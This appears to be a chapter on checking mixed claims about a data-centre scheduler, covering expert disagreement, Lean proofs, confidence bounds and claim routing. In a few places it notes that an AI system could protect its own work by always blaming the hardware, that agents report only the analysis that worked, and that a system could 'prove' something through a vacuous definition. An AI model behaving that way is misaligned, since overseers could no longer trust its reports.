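The last step of the procedure sends disagreements to a more senior person, assuming that expertise will settle them. Two large studies suggest that whether it does depends on the question.

For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists in journalism and policy judge AI-written answers about current affairs. They measured the specialists' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance. Alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source an answer cited and 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.39 for whether a factual claim was true.

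Surprisingly, experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Wilde and colleagues read the experts' reasons and found that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can know of the same government statements and still differ on whether they amount to "most". Sauron's disagreements with its human judges at the previous stage of checking had a similar cause. For neutrality, the experts had a flowchart with named rules and examples, which left them less room to differ.

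Senior experts made the final decision on disputed claims. This gives each claim a single label, but the label partly reflects how strict the experts chose to be. Expert labels also contained mistakes. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim had a real ambiguity or technical flaw. An operator who scores an AI reviewer against expert labels will therefore count some of its correct judgments as errors.

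*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines judgements closer to those needed for research claims. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently.

The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginal or not significant. Because they judged most criticisms correct, they would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which they consider better suited to such lopsided ratings. It was 0.82 for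 correctness and 0.44 for significance.

Judgements of a whole paper can vary even more. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2014 and 2021. Each time, two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI system that perfectly predicted one committee's decisions would therefore have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

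AI reviewers can be useful, but they don't solve this problem. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But GPT-5.2 was wrong more often, with 86.2% of its criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% for those human reviewers. Newer models have since replaced all three that the researchers tested.

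Several AI reviewers give less varied criticism than several people do. Two AI reviewers raised the same criticism in about 21% of the possible pairings of their comments, compared with about 3% for two people. Three AI reviewers together raised fewer than half of the criticisms that the human reviewers made. An operator who replaces three people with three models will probably lose some objections that only one of those people would have raised.

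Clearer standards can reduce disagreement. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, alpha on their validation set rose from 0.74 to 0.82. The operators could do the same for fairness. Suppose two department heads say the scheduler is fair and a third says it isn't. When asked for their reasons, all three might accept a rule that no department's mean wait should be more than twice another's. The operators can then use the queue log to check whether the scheduler meets the rule. Whether "twice" is the right limit is still a judgement, and the record should name the people who made it.

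## Claims that combine mathematics, prediction and fact

X is the claim that the nightly jobs will never miss their nine-hour deadline. The operators still have not determined whether it is true. X is a mixed claim, meaning its truth depends on parts of more than one type.

### Five kinds of mixed claim

The easiest kind to check is a conjunction, in which "and" joins claims that don't depend on one another. "The running time is at most twice the shortest possible, and last week's trial covered 400 machines" is true exactly when both halves are true. The operators can split it, check each half by the method that suits it, and reject the whole if either half fails.

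The other four kinds of claim contain an inference that joins their parts, and someone who checks only the parts will miss it. One kind applies a theorem to the world. For example, "No run on these 400 machines will take more than twice the shortest possible time" combines M with the factual assumption that these machines are identical.

A prediction can also come from a model. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, gave AI agents the problem of working out when a cup of coffee at 90 °C will cool to 60 °C. In a common model, the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's shrinks by the same proportion every minute. If the gap falls to 37% of its size every 40 minutes, the coffee takes 40 × ln(70/40), or about 22 minutes, in a room at 20 °C. In a room at 25 °C it takes about 25 minutes. The calculation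 is exact in both cases, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the model and the thermometer reading.

Other claims draw causal conclusions from data, such as "the new scheduler cut waiting by 12%". The operators confirmed that waiting fell, but the fall could have several causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, aggressive children might seek out the games, or neglect might cause both.

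*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that AI agents make such mistakes more likely, because an agent can quickly produce many plausible analyses and report the one that worked. The agent may never have run the analyses that would have refuted the claim. Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. Here, an agent could check whether fewer people were at work in the second week.

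The operators could remove much of the doubt by choosing ten pairs of similar days and tossing a coin to decide which day of each pair gets the new scheduler. If the choice of scheduler made no difference, the chance that the new one had the shorter wait in all ten pairs would be 1 in 1,024. With the coin tosses, the operators no longer have to assume that nothing else favoured the new scheduler, but they must still make sure that one day's backlog doesn't carry over to the next.

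The last kind is a universal safety claim, such as "no list of jobs will ever make the scheduler start two jobs on one machine at once". Someone could prove this mathematically for a model of the program, but the operators care whether it holds for the machines in their building.

X combines several of these kinds. It applies a theorem to real machines, uses the result to predict future nights, and says "never".

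### The premises behind X

Suppose that the nine hours run from 9 pm to 6 am, and that for each night there is a plan that finishes the jobs in four hours. Any such plan proves that the shortest possible run takes at most four hours, so the operators don't have to find the shortest plan. By M, the scheduler then takes at most eight hours, which leaves at least an hour before the deadline.

This argument needs more than M. The operators write down what else has to be true and who will check it:

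| Premise | Type | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| M holds for the scheduling rule | Mathematical | Lean, plus a person who compares the statement with the claim | The engineer who approved the statement |
| Each night's jobs fit a four-hour plan | Prediction | Past job lengths and a record of earlier forecasts | The capacity planner |
| All 400 machines are equally fast and work all night | Fact and prediction | Hardware records and power meters | The hardware team |
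| The program follows the rule and keeps running | Fact and prediction | A replay of its decisions, and the service log | The software team |

Each team listed what it knew about, and the list looks complete. One way to test it is to write the inference in Lean and see whether the conclusion follows. This version uses the theorem `M` and the definitions from the earlier formal statement, with all times in whole seconds:

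```lean
theorem X_one_night (p : Jobs) (a : Plan) (delay : ℕ)
    (h_plan : finish p a ≤ 4 * 3600)
    (h_delay : delay ≤ 3600) :
    delay + finish p (greedy p) ≤ 9 * 3600 := by
  have := M p a (4 * 3600) h_plan
  omega
```

Here `delay` is the time between 9 pm and the start of the first job. M limits the length of the run, but the deadline is a clock time, so the argument works only if the run starts by 10 pm. The proof fails without the line `h_delay`. Nobody had listed this premise because the run has to wait for the evening backup, which belongs to another department.

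According to the backup team's log, the backup finished by 9.50 pm on 84 of the last 90 nights and after 10 pm on the other six. On those six nights, the argument did not guarantee that the run would finish in time, although the run may well have done so.

Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Like the Lean example, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats a premise as missing if the stated ones don't entail the conclusion. Unnecessary premises are also common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), an automated system rewrote arguments as premises and conclusions, and 32.2% of its reconstructions contained premises that the proof never used. The researchers removed those premises with a logic solver. A pipeline should remove them too, or the operators could spend a week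 checking a premise that X doesn't need.

Lean can't find every missing premise. The theorem `X_one_night` has no line about broken machines because the definition of `finish` assumes that every machine works all night. It has no line about the software either, because `greedy` stands for the rule, not the program the data centre runs. A reader has to look for such premises in the definitions.

The earlier checks on F have already produced bad news about two premises in the table. Twelve machines drew no power last week, and the scheduler crashed on Wednesday. A false premise doesn't make X false, and sometimes a weaker premise is enough. A four-hour plan for 400 machines contains at most 1,600 machine-hours of work and no job longer than four hours. Suppose that only 388 machines are available, and that the last job to finish takes *p* hours. All 388 were busy until it started, so it started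 after at most (1,600 − *p*)/388 hours. The whole run therefore takes at most

(1,600 − *p*)/388 + *p* hours,

which is largest when *p* is 4 and comes to about 8.11 hours. The run still meets the deadline if it starts within 53 minutes of 9 pm. If it starts at 9 pm exactly, the argument works with as few as 320 machines. The crash is harder to repair in this way, because M says nothing about the old program that took over the queue.

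### How confidence combines

Few of these premises will be certain. Leaving aside the software and the start time for now, suppose the operators are 99% confident in M, 90% confident that the machines will keep working next month, and 80% confident that every night's jobs will fit a four-hour plan.

If the three premises are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.71. But they may not be independent. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, points out that the probability of A and B is not in general the probability of A times the probability of B.

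The operators can still calculate a minimum probability that all three premises are true. The chances that the premises are false are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, so the chance that at least one is false is the sum of these chances, 0.31. The probability that all three are true is therefore at least 0.69, however the premises depend on each other. It is at most 0.8, because all three can't be more likely to be true than the least certain one.

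Shared causes made extra sensors less useful, but they make it more likely that all of an argument's premises hold. One false premise is enough to break the argument, so it breaks less often when the premises fail together. If a heatwave both breaks machines and slows down jobs, both premises can fail in the same month instead of in separate months, and the chance that all the premises hold may rise from 0.71 towards 0.8.

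The same arithmetic shows where more checking would help:

| Change | Minimum confidence | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| M rises from 0.99 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Machines rise from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Job lengths rise from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Perfect certainty about M would add only one percentage point. An operator who sees Lean accept a proof may feel sure about the whole argument, even though the proof has removed almost none of the risk. AI systems make a similar mistake. *Into the Unknown* (2026) inspected 64 of 105 research submissions from nine AI agents and found that the agents often treated limited checks as evidence that they had met broader requirements.

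*From Formulation to Articulation* recommends grading a paper's reasoning separately from its computations. Grades for reasoning range from no complete check to a formal proof, and those for computation from ordinary numerical experiments to an independently reproduced certificate. Suppose a paper reduces a theorem to a finite calculation and certifies the calculation, but nobody has checked the reduction. The theorem is still provisional, because the weakest indispensable step determines the overall assessment.

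The chance that every step of X holds is at most 0.8, the chance for the weakest step, and at least 0.69, which is 1 minus the sum of the steps' failure chances. With many steps, the lower limit can be much lower than the chance for the weakest step. For example, if each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true can be anywhere from zero to 95%, and is about 36% if the steps are independent.

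These figures describe the premises, not X. If the inference is valid, the probability of X is at least the probability that all its premises are true. It may be higher, because the run can finish early even on a night when a premise is false. The figures also cover only the listed premises, so leaving out the start time amounts to treating it as certain.

### A verified calculation on unverified inputs

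Koomullil's system shows how a small error in an unchecked input can become a large one even when the calculation is correct. The system estimates how closely a product matches a patent claim. A claim lists several elements, and a product infringes it only if every element is present.

A language-processing component splits the patent claim into elements and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how well the product's documents match it. Nothing verifies these scores. A second component combines them, and a Lean proof guarantees that its main calculation follows the stated rules. Koomullil compares this with a formally verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right but leaves the input figures to the user.

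In his example, a claim about a computer memory module begins with three elements. The circuit board scores 0.90, the memory devices mounted on it score 0.87, and their organisation into groups called ranks scores 0.82. Their weights are 0.3, 1 and 2. Each element depends on the one before it, and if an element scores below 0.65, any element that depends on it counts as zero. All three pass, so their weighted average is

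(0.3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.87 + 2 × 0.82) / 3.3 ≈ 84.2%.

If the language model had given the memory devices a score of 0.65 instead of 0.87, the result would have fallen to 77.6%. At 0.64, the third element would have counted as zero and the result would have fallen to 27.6%. A change of 0.01 in an unverified score can therefore change the verified result by 50 percentage points.

Something similar happens in Koomullil's full 15-element example. Under a different reading of the claim's wording, the ranks score only 0.58, and three later elements drop to zero. The Lean certificate is valid under both readings, so it can't show which one a court would adopt.

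The design is still useful because it makes clear where the guarantee begins. Two experts who disagree about the result know the arithmetic is right and can argue about the scores. But the example is synthetic, with no real product and no court decision to compare it with, so it doesn't show whether the results would be accurate in practice. Several of the system's other analyses also rest on informal proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

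For X, the four-hour plan is an input of this kind. An operator who wants to trust the eight-hour guarantee should ask how accurate the job lengths are and how close the result is to a threshold. If the run starts at 9 pm with every machine working, there is an hour of slack, so every job could be 12.5% longer before the guarantee reached nine hours.

### Three proposals for connecting proofs to the world

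Medvedev and colleagues want scientists to write down their assumptions and leave the reasoning to AI systems and Lean. An AI agent proposes a mathematical model and the assumptions it needs, then writes a proof, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows. A scientist reads the assumptions and conclusions and sends back any that seem wrong.

In one task, an agent has to predict the colour of the next ball from a box of 50 after someone has drawn ten black ones. A short argument in ordinary language can easily leave out whether the drawn balls go back in the box, but the formal version has to state it. If the box started with exactly 38 black balls, the probability that the next is black is 28/40, or 70%, if the drawn balls stay out, and 38/50, or 76%, if each goes back.

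The other tasks were to estimate the fish population of a lake, decide when to add salt to water so that it boils sooner, and predict how coffee cools. Two agents, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on each task separately. Both gave correct answers with accepted proofs on all four tasks. The scientist had to read between 16 and 97 lines per task, while the full proofs were 115 to 428 lines long.

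The saving is real but varies between tasks. Claude's solution to the fish problem needed 43 passes through Lean and six rounds of human review, and the reviewer had to read nearly a quarter of the final proof. Four small tasks also can't show how often a scientist would approve a plausible but false assumption, which is the error that matters most in this arrangement.

Medvedev and colleagues argue that people can't delegate the approval of assumptions to a machine. Lean derives conclusions from assumptions, whereas scientists often infer a general theory from observations, and no amount of data can prove such a theory. Scientists can express this reasoning in Lean only by adding another assumption, such as a probability model, and someone has to judge whether that assumption fits the world.

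This is a good argument for human review of the model, but it applies more to some assumptions than others. The operators learned from power meters that 12 machines were off, and software could make that comparison every night. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that automates part of this work. It gives the verdict "verified" only if Lean accepts the proof and every axiom in it has an approved origin. An axiom can be a standard one, come from the system's fixed definitions, correspond to a tool's recorded observation, or follow from an audited rule about a particular source. The operators could similarly attach a meter reading or log entry to each factual premise, so that a reader would know which sensor to check, since a sensor could still be wrong.

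Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, point out that even when a formal proof in physics is valid and states what its author meant, someone must still ask whether its assumptions suit the system that physicists are studying. A proof assistant can't answer that question. The researchers' example is a theorem that a moving particle's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is never negative. The theorem follows easily because the Lean definition of a particle includes a proof that its mass is positive. Physicists need experiments to determine whether a particular object behaves like this simple particle, which has no charge or spin.

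Krippendorf and colleagues think formal proofs in physics are useful despite this. A physicist can start from the equations used in a particular calculation and prove what follows from them, without first deriving all of physics from a single set of axioms. The result is conditional, and writing out its conditions can expose mistakes. One formalisation showed that a widely cited 2006 paper on the stability of a particle-physics model missed some edge cases.

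They also advise people to write physical assumptions as hypotheses of a theorem, like `h_delay` in the example above, and not as new axioms. Suppose that one engineer at the data centre adds an axiom that exactly 400 machines ran last week, and another adds one that exactly 388 did. Lean can then prove that 400 equals 388, and from that contradiction it can prove anything, including that every deadline will be met. If the two figures are instead hypotheses of one theorem, the contradiction affects only that theorem.

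A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is useless, because no situation satisfies them. Before relying on a theorem, someone should find at least one realistic case to which it applies. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest similar tests for definitions, such as checking them against known special cases and limits. They also warn that some theorems with impressive names only restate what a definition already contains. For example, an AI system could "prove" that machines never fail by defining a machine as something that never fails.

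Their third warning is that a guarantee about an idealised algorithm applies to a real program only if someone has accounted for the details of the implementation. For M, those details include what the program does when two machines become free at the same moment or when a job doesn't report that it has finished.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, propose putting the data inside the formal system. Their system contains the axioms of arithmetic, mathematical definitions and what they call empirical definitions. The empirical definitions consist of a schema and a list of recorded facts. The schema defines what each symbol means, such as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and the list gives the observed values, such as 1 for today.

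These additions allow Lean-style deductions about observations. But Kim and Kang note that the empirical definitions produce no new theorems about numbers, so the data centre's logs cannot affect whether M is provable.

Kim and Kang call a derivation "proper" if it uses only the axioms, the definitions and what follows from them, and "mere" if it also assumes something about the data as a whole. In machine learning, the usual assumption is that observations are independent and all come from the same probability distribution. No finite record of observations implies this. If the aim is to learn the true probability, they argue that the assumption is also circular, because it presupposes part of the structure the learner is trying to discover.

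Under this distinction, the operators could enter the job lengths from the last 90 nights as facts and derive that a four-hour plan existed on each of those nights. To conclude that one will exist tomorrow, they would also have to assume that future nights will resemble past ones, so X has no proper derivation from the logs.

This standard would be far too strict as a condition for accepting claims, because it would rule out P and almost every other forecast, however good the forecaster's track record. The distinction is more useful as a label for premises that go beyond the record, so that the operators can ask what evidence supports each extrapolation. Even a proper derivation doesn't guarantee truth. Kim and Kang say that whether a derived value is true of the world is a separate question, and their system doesn't determine whether a record is correct.

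### What "never" adds

An argument about one night doesn't establish that the deadline will never be missed. Suppose all the premises hold on any given night with probability 99%, and the nights are independent. The chance that they hold every night for a year is 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or about 2.6%.

A clean record is only weak evidence that a system never fails. If the nightly run had met its deadline on all of the last 90 nights, the operators could use Lijo's rule for runs of successes to say, with 95% confidence, that it misses on fewer than about 3.3% of nights. That still allows for about 12 misses a year. The rule also holds only if the nights are independent and alike, an assumption that Kim and Kang do not take for granted.

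*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why tests can't settle such claims. One bad input shows that a program is unsafe, but passing a finite set of tests doesn't show that it is safe unless the tests are known to cover every case. A real computer has finitely many states, but *n* bits of memory allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them, too many to check.

A proof can cover every case without checking each one. It often uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. To prove that a scheduler never runs two jobs on one machine at once, someone could use the invariant that every machine marked "free" has no job and every machine marked "busy" has exactly one. At the start, all machines are marked "free" and have no jobs. The scheduler gives a job only to a machine marked "free" and then marks it "busy", and it marks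 a machine "free" only when its job ends. The invariant therefore holds after every step, so no machine ever has two jobs at once.

Kang and Kim list four sources of risk that remain after such a proof. The proof checker may have a bug, the underlying theory may be inconsistent, the definition of safety may be wrong, or the model may not match the system as built. The first two risks are common to all proofs in the same system, and experts study them closely. The last is specific to each installation. For example, if a machine loses its network connection, the program might mark it "free" while it is still working on a job. The machine could then receive a second job, even though the proof about the model is valid.

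The paper defines "assurance" as having a proof, with no degrees in between, so an unproved scheduler has the same assurance after 90 clean nights as after none. That definition makes sense for deciding whether someone has established a claim that uses the word "never". It is less helpful to an operator choosing between two unproved schedulers, only one of which has a long clean record.

### When the deadline is missed

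Suppose that one night next month the run ends at 9 am, three hours late. If the inference was valid, at least one premise is false, but the missed deadline doesn't show which.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argues that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They need other theories to derive a prediction from it, and others to interpret their instruments. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of these theories is wrong, but not which.

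Franz Neumann proposed a hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener derived from it that light and dark bands should appear in a certain experiment. When they didn't, he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could survive if physicists gave up that assumption and measured brightness by potential energy instead.

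Duhem made the same point about Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many physicists took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted Newton's system as a whole, and that physicists could have built a different particle theory to fit the result. Even refuting every particle theory would not have proved the wave theory, because there might be a third kind of theory that nobody had thought of.

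He compared a physicist with a doctor. A watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body.

In the middle of the twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could give up that belief, or decide that they are on the wrong street or have forgotten what brick looks like. Quine thought people could in principle revise even mathematics and logic, though they usually prefer the smallest change that fits the evidence. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis.

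This choice can be difficult in practice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Duhem hoped that scientists could use good sense to decide when to give up a hypothesis, but sensible astronomers still made the wrong choice about Mercury.

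Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem has been misread as saying that any belief can survive any evidence. Duhem held that no experiment conclusively refutes a single hypothesis, but it doesn't follow that someone can always rescue the hypothesis by changing something else. For the operators, blaming a broken machine is reasonable only if the meters show that a machine broke.

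The operators are closer to Duhem's watchmaker than to his doctor, because they can examine most of their premises separately. The backup log shows when the run could start, and the power meters show which machines were working. They can use the actual job lengths to look for a four-hour plan, or replay the night's job list to see whether the program followed its rule. Each check depends on further assumptions, such as accurate clocks, so Duhem's problem remains, but it is smaller when the checks use instruments that don't share the same faults.

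The checks might find more than one false premise. The operators can then rerun the night in a simulator and change one premise at a time. Suppose that the backup delayed the start by two and a half hours, and that unusually long jobs stretched the run from seven hours to nine and a half:

| Start | Job lengths | Run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 11.30 pm | Unusually long | 9 am |
| 9 pm | Unusually long | 6.30 am |
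| 11.30 pm | As assumed | 6.30 am |
| 9 pm | As assumed | 4 am |

Correcting either fault alone makes the run finish two and a half hours earlier, but still half an hour late. Someone who recorded only whether the run met the deadline might conclude that neither fault mattered. It is therefore worth recording the size of each effect, and testing combinations when no single change solves the problem. The number of combinations doubles with each added premise, so five premises would take 32 simulations. The simulator is also a model, so the operators should first confirm that it reproduces the 9 am finish.

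The AI system that wrote the scheduler shouldn't decide which premise to blame. It could protect its own work by blaming the hardware every time. Even without such a motive, AI agents are unreliable at this task. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents routinely ignored evidence they had gathered and failed to revise beliefs that the data contradicted. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its stated beliefs. When the researchers required the agent to keep a register of its beliefs, it usually recorded an update after finding new evidence.

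Agents can do better with firm rules. The agents in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) tested a theoretical result in the laboratory. One set of measurements met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set beforehand but failed independent checks on the experiment. The agents recorded the result as inconclusive, then changed how they took the measurements without relaxing the criteria.

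That case also shows that a successful prediction doesn't confirm every premise behind it. If the nightly jobs finish at 4 am, the machines may still have been slower than assumed, with shorter jobs making up the difference. The operators should keep checking the premises even on nights when the deadline is met.

### A procedure for mixed claims

1. **Write the claim as premises and an inference.** Include the dates, machines and conditions it covers, and replace "never" with a period if that is what the author means.
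2. **Check the inference separately.** Assume that every premise is true and ask whether the conclusion follows. Use a proof assistant where the argument is mathematical. Add any premise the argument lacks and remove any it doesn't use.
3. **Search the definitions.** Ask what each term takes for granted about the real system, and add those assumptions to the list.
4. **Name an owner for every premise.** The owner chooses a check that suits the premise's type and returns a verdict by an agreed date. A premise without an owner stays unresolved.
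5. **Report the weakest premise.** Give its verdict beside the conclusion, along with the minimum confidence for all the premises together. If any premise has no figure, give no combined figure.
6. **Agree in advance how to investigate a failure.** Someone other than the claim's author decides which premise to revise and records the reason.

The inference to X is valid once the start time is listed as a premise. M has passed its check, but the start-time premise was false on six of the last 90 nights, twelve machines were off during the trial, and the scheduler crashed once. The operators therefore reject the argument for X. They leave X itself unresolved because they have no evidence yet that the nightly jobs will miss a deadline.

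They can ask the AI system for a narrower, usable claim: "The run will finish by 6 am if it starts by 9.50 pm, at least 388 equally fast machines and the new scheduler work throughout, and the jobs could be scheduled to finish in four hours on 400 such machines." With 388 machines, the latest calculated finish is about 5.57 am. Each evening at 9.50, the operators can check whether the backup has finished and how many machines are on. If the backup is still running or fewer than 388 machines are on, they still have eight hours to postpone less urgent jobs.

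## Testing whether routing beats a single check for everything

The operators have used a proof assistant, queue logs, power meters and several reviewers to check one short report, and they are still waiting for next month's trial. A capable AI judge could have given a verdict on every claim within seconds. Routing has to outperform that judge by enough to justify the extra work.

### The case for each arrangement

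A general AI judge needs no labels, so labelling mistakes don't affect it. It also reads the whole report, and might notice that M assumes identical machines while another page mentions a new batch of faster ones. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a general checker that uses the same tools and procedure for reports, spreadsheets and code. Only its "skills", short notes on particular kinds of mistake, are specialised. For example, one skill is an instruction to test whether a growth rate covers the years in its label.

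People could instead review everything, though time is the main obstacle. They can ask what a report left out, and someone who signs off on a claim can answer for it later.

A fixed series starts every claim with the check that takes the fewest resources, then moves on to more demanding ones. It needs no labels either, but it does need a rule for what a pass means. If the first acceptance ends the series, a lenient first check can accept false claims that no later check gets to reject. If a claim must pass every check, F never passes the proof assistant. A workable series lets early checks reject claims but not accept them. This limits the savings, because if 90% of claims are true, at least 90% should still reach the last and most demanding check.

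Escalation routes claims by the judge's confidence instead of by claim type. The judge decides the claims on which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger judge or a person. This works well if the judge's confidence is low when it is wrong.

Routing's main advantage is that some checks can establish facts that a judge can only estimate. Power meters showed that 12 machines were off during last week's trial, which a judge could not have discovered by reading carefully. The arguments against routing are that labellers make mistakes, some claims don't fit one type, and someone has to maintain several checks.

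A single AI agent can both route claims and check them. *VerifiAgent* (2025) describes an agent that chooses a Python interpreter for calculations, a search engine for general knowledge, and a combination of tools for mixed tasks. Operators of such an agent need to record which check it chose and test whether it chose well.

### When misrouting cancels the gain

All the figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose the right check accepts 2% of false claims, the wrong check accepts 60%, and 5% of claims go to the wrong check. The share of false claims that pass is

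0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.019 + 0.030 = 0.049,

or 4.9%. Misrouting accounts for 3 of those 4.9 percentage points. Perfect labels would reduce the total to 2%, while making every specialised check perfect would reduce it only to 3%.

Now suppose a general judge accepts 15% of false claims. If a share *r* of claims go to the wrong check, routing accepts 0.02 + 0.58*r* of false claims. This equals 0.15 when *r* is 0.13/0.58, so routing stops paying once about 22% of claims are misrouted. The limit depends heavily on how good the judge is:

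| False claims the general judge accepts | Misrouting rate at which routing loses its advantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% |

A data centre that misroutes 5% of its claims would therefore gain almost nothing over a judge that accepts only 5% of false ones.

The damage also depends on how the wrong check handles a claim it can't settle. If it usually returns "unresolved" and accepts only 10% of the false claims it receives, the total falls from 4.9% to 2.4%. Designing each check to return "unresolved" for claims of the wrong type may be easier than perfecting the labels.

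An average misrouting rate can hide a much higher rate among false claims. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and labellers misroute 20% of the false claims but only 3.3% of the true ones. The overall rate is still 5%, but false claims now pass 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 13.6% of the time, nearly as often as with the general judge. Misrouting could easily be this uneven if false claims tend to be vaguer than true ones.

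Costs matter too. Suppose the data centre receives 1,000 claims a week: 100 mathematical claims, 200 predictions, 640 reported facts and 60 that need a human reviewer. Of the 1,000, 100 are false. Labelling costs 5p a claim and the general judge costs 10p. A formal proof costs £5, scoring a prediction 50p, checking a record 20p, and half an hour of a reviewer's time £30. Reviewers have 40 hours a week and accept 10% of the false claims they see.

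| Arrangement | False claims accepted, out of 100 | Weekly cost | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General judge | 15 | £100 | 0 |
| People review everything | 10 | £30,000 | 500 |
| General judge, with people reviewing its 80 least certain acceptances | about 8 | £2,500 | 40 |
| Routing, with 5% misrouted | about 5 | £2,578 | 30 |

The third row assumes that those 80 acceptances include half of the judge's 15 mistakes. Routing costs £2,478 more than the general judge and stops about ten more false claims, or roughly £245 each. That is worth paying if a false claim could lead to a failed rollout, but not if it would only put a wrong number in a newsletter.

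Reviewers account for 70% of the cost of routing, although they see only 6% of the claims, and they are the easiest part to overload. If a cautious labeller sends them another 40 doubtful claims a week, they need 50 hours instead of 30. They have only 40, so 20 claims go unread each week. If they had to review every claim, they would get through 80 a week and leave 920 unresolved.

The table does not include delay. Routing settles predictions only after the event, whereas the judge gives a verdict immediately. But the judge's verdict on P is another forecast, so the operators still have to wait for the trial to settle P.

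### What experiments have compared

No published experiment appears to have given the same mixture of proofs, forecasts and reported facts to both a pipeline that routes claims by type and a single check. The nearest direct comparison is in *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which divided the requirements in an instruction into two types. Hard constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword, are easy to test with code, while soft constraints, such as a formal style, require judgement. The task was to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better.

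| Check | Accuracy when the worse response broke only hard constraints | Accuracy when it broke only soft constraints | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for everything | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Language model (QwQ-32B) for everything | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard constraints, the model for soft ones | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The two checks had opposite weaknesses, so choosing between them by claim type worked better than using either one for everything. Models trained with the combination also did clearly better than models trained with either check alone. QwQ-32B was particularly bad at checking lengths and keywords, and a current model would probably do better, so the gap may now be smaller.

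*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested a system in which a language model reads an instruction and decides whether to check the responses for factual accuracy, compliance with hard constraints, or both. The researchers compared this system with a single model that scored the responses directly and with a version that always used the right check. All versions also used a score from a model trained on human preferences.

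| Model | Benchmark | One scorer for everything | System chooses the check | Always the right check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench (facts) | 55.4% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench (facts) | 58.8% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | IFBench (instructions) | 58.8% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench (facts) | 44.8% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench (facts) | 55.5% | 52.9% | 73.1% |
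| Llama 3 8B | IFBench (instructions) | 57.2% | 66.9% | 68.5% |

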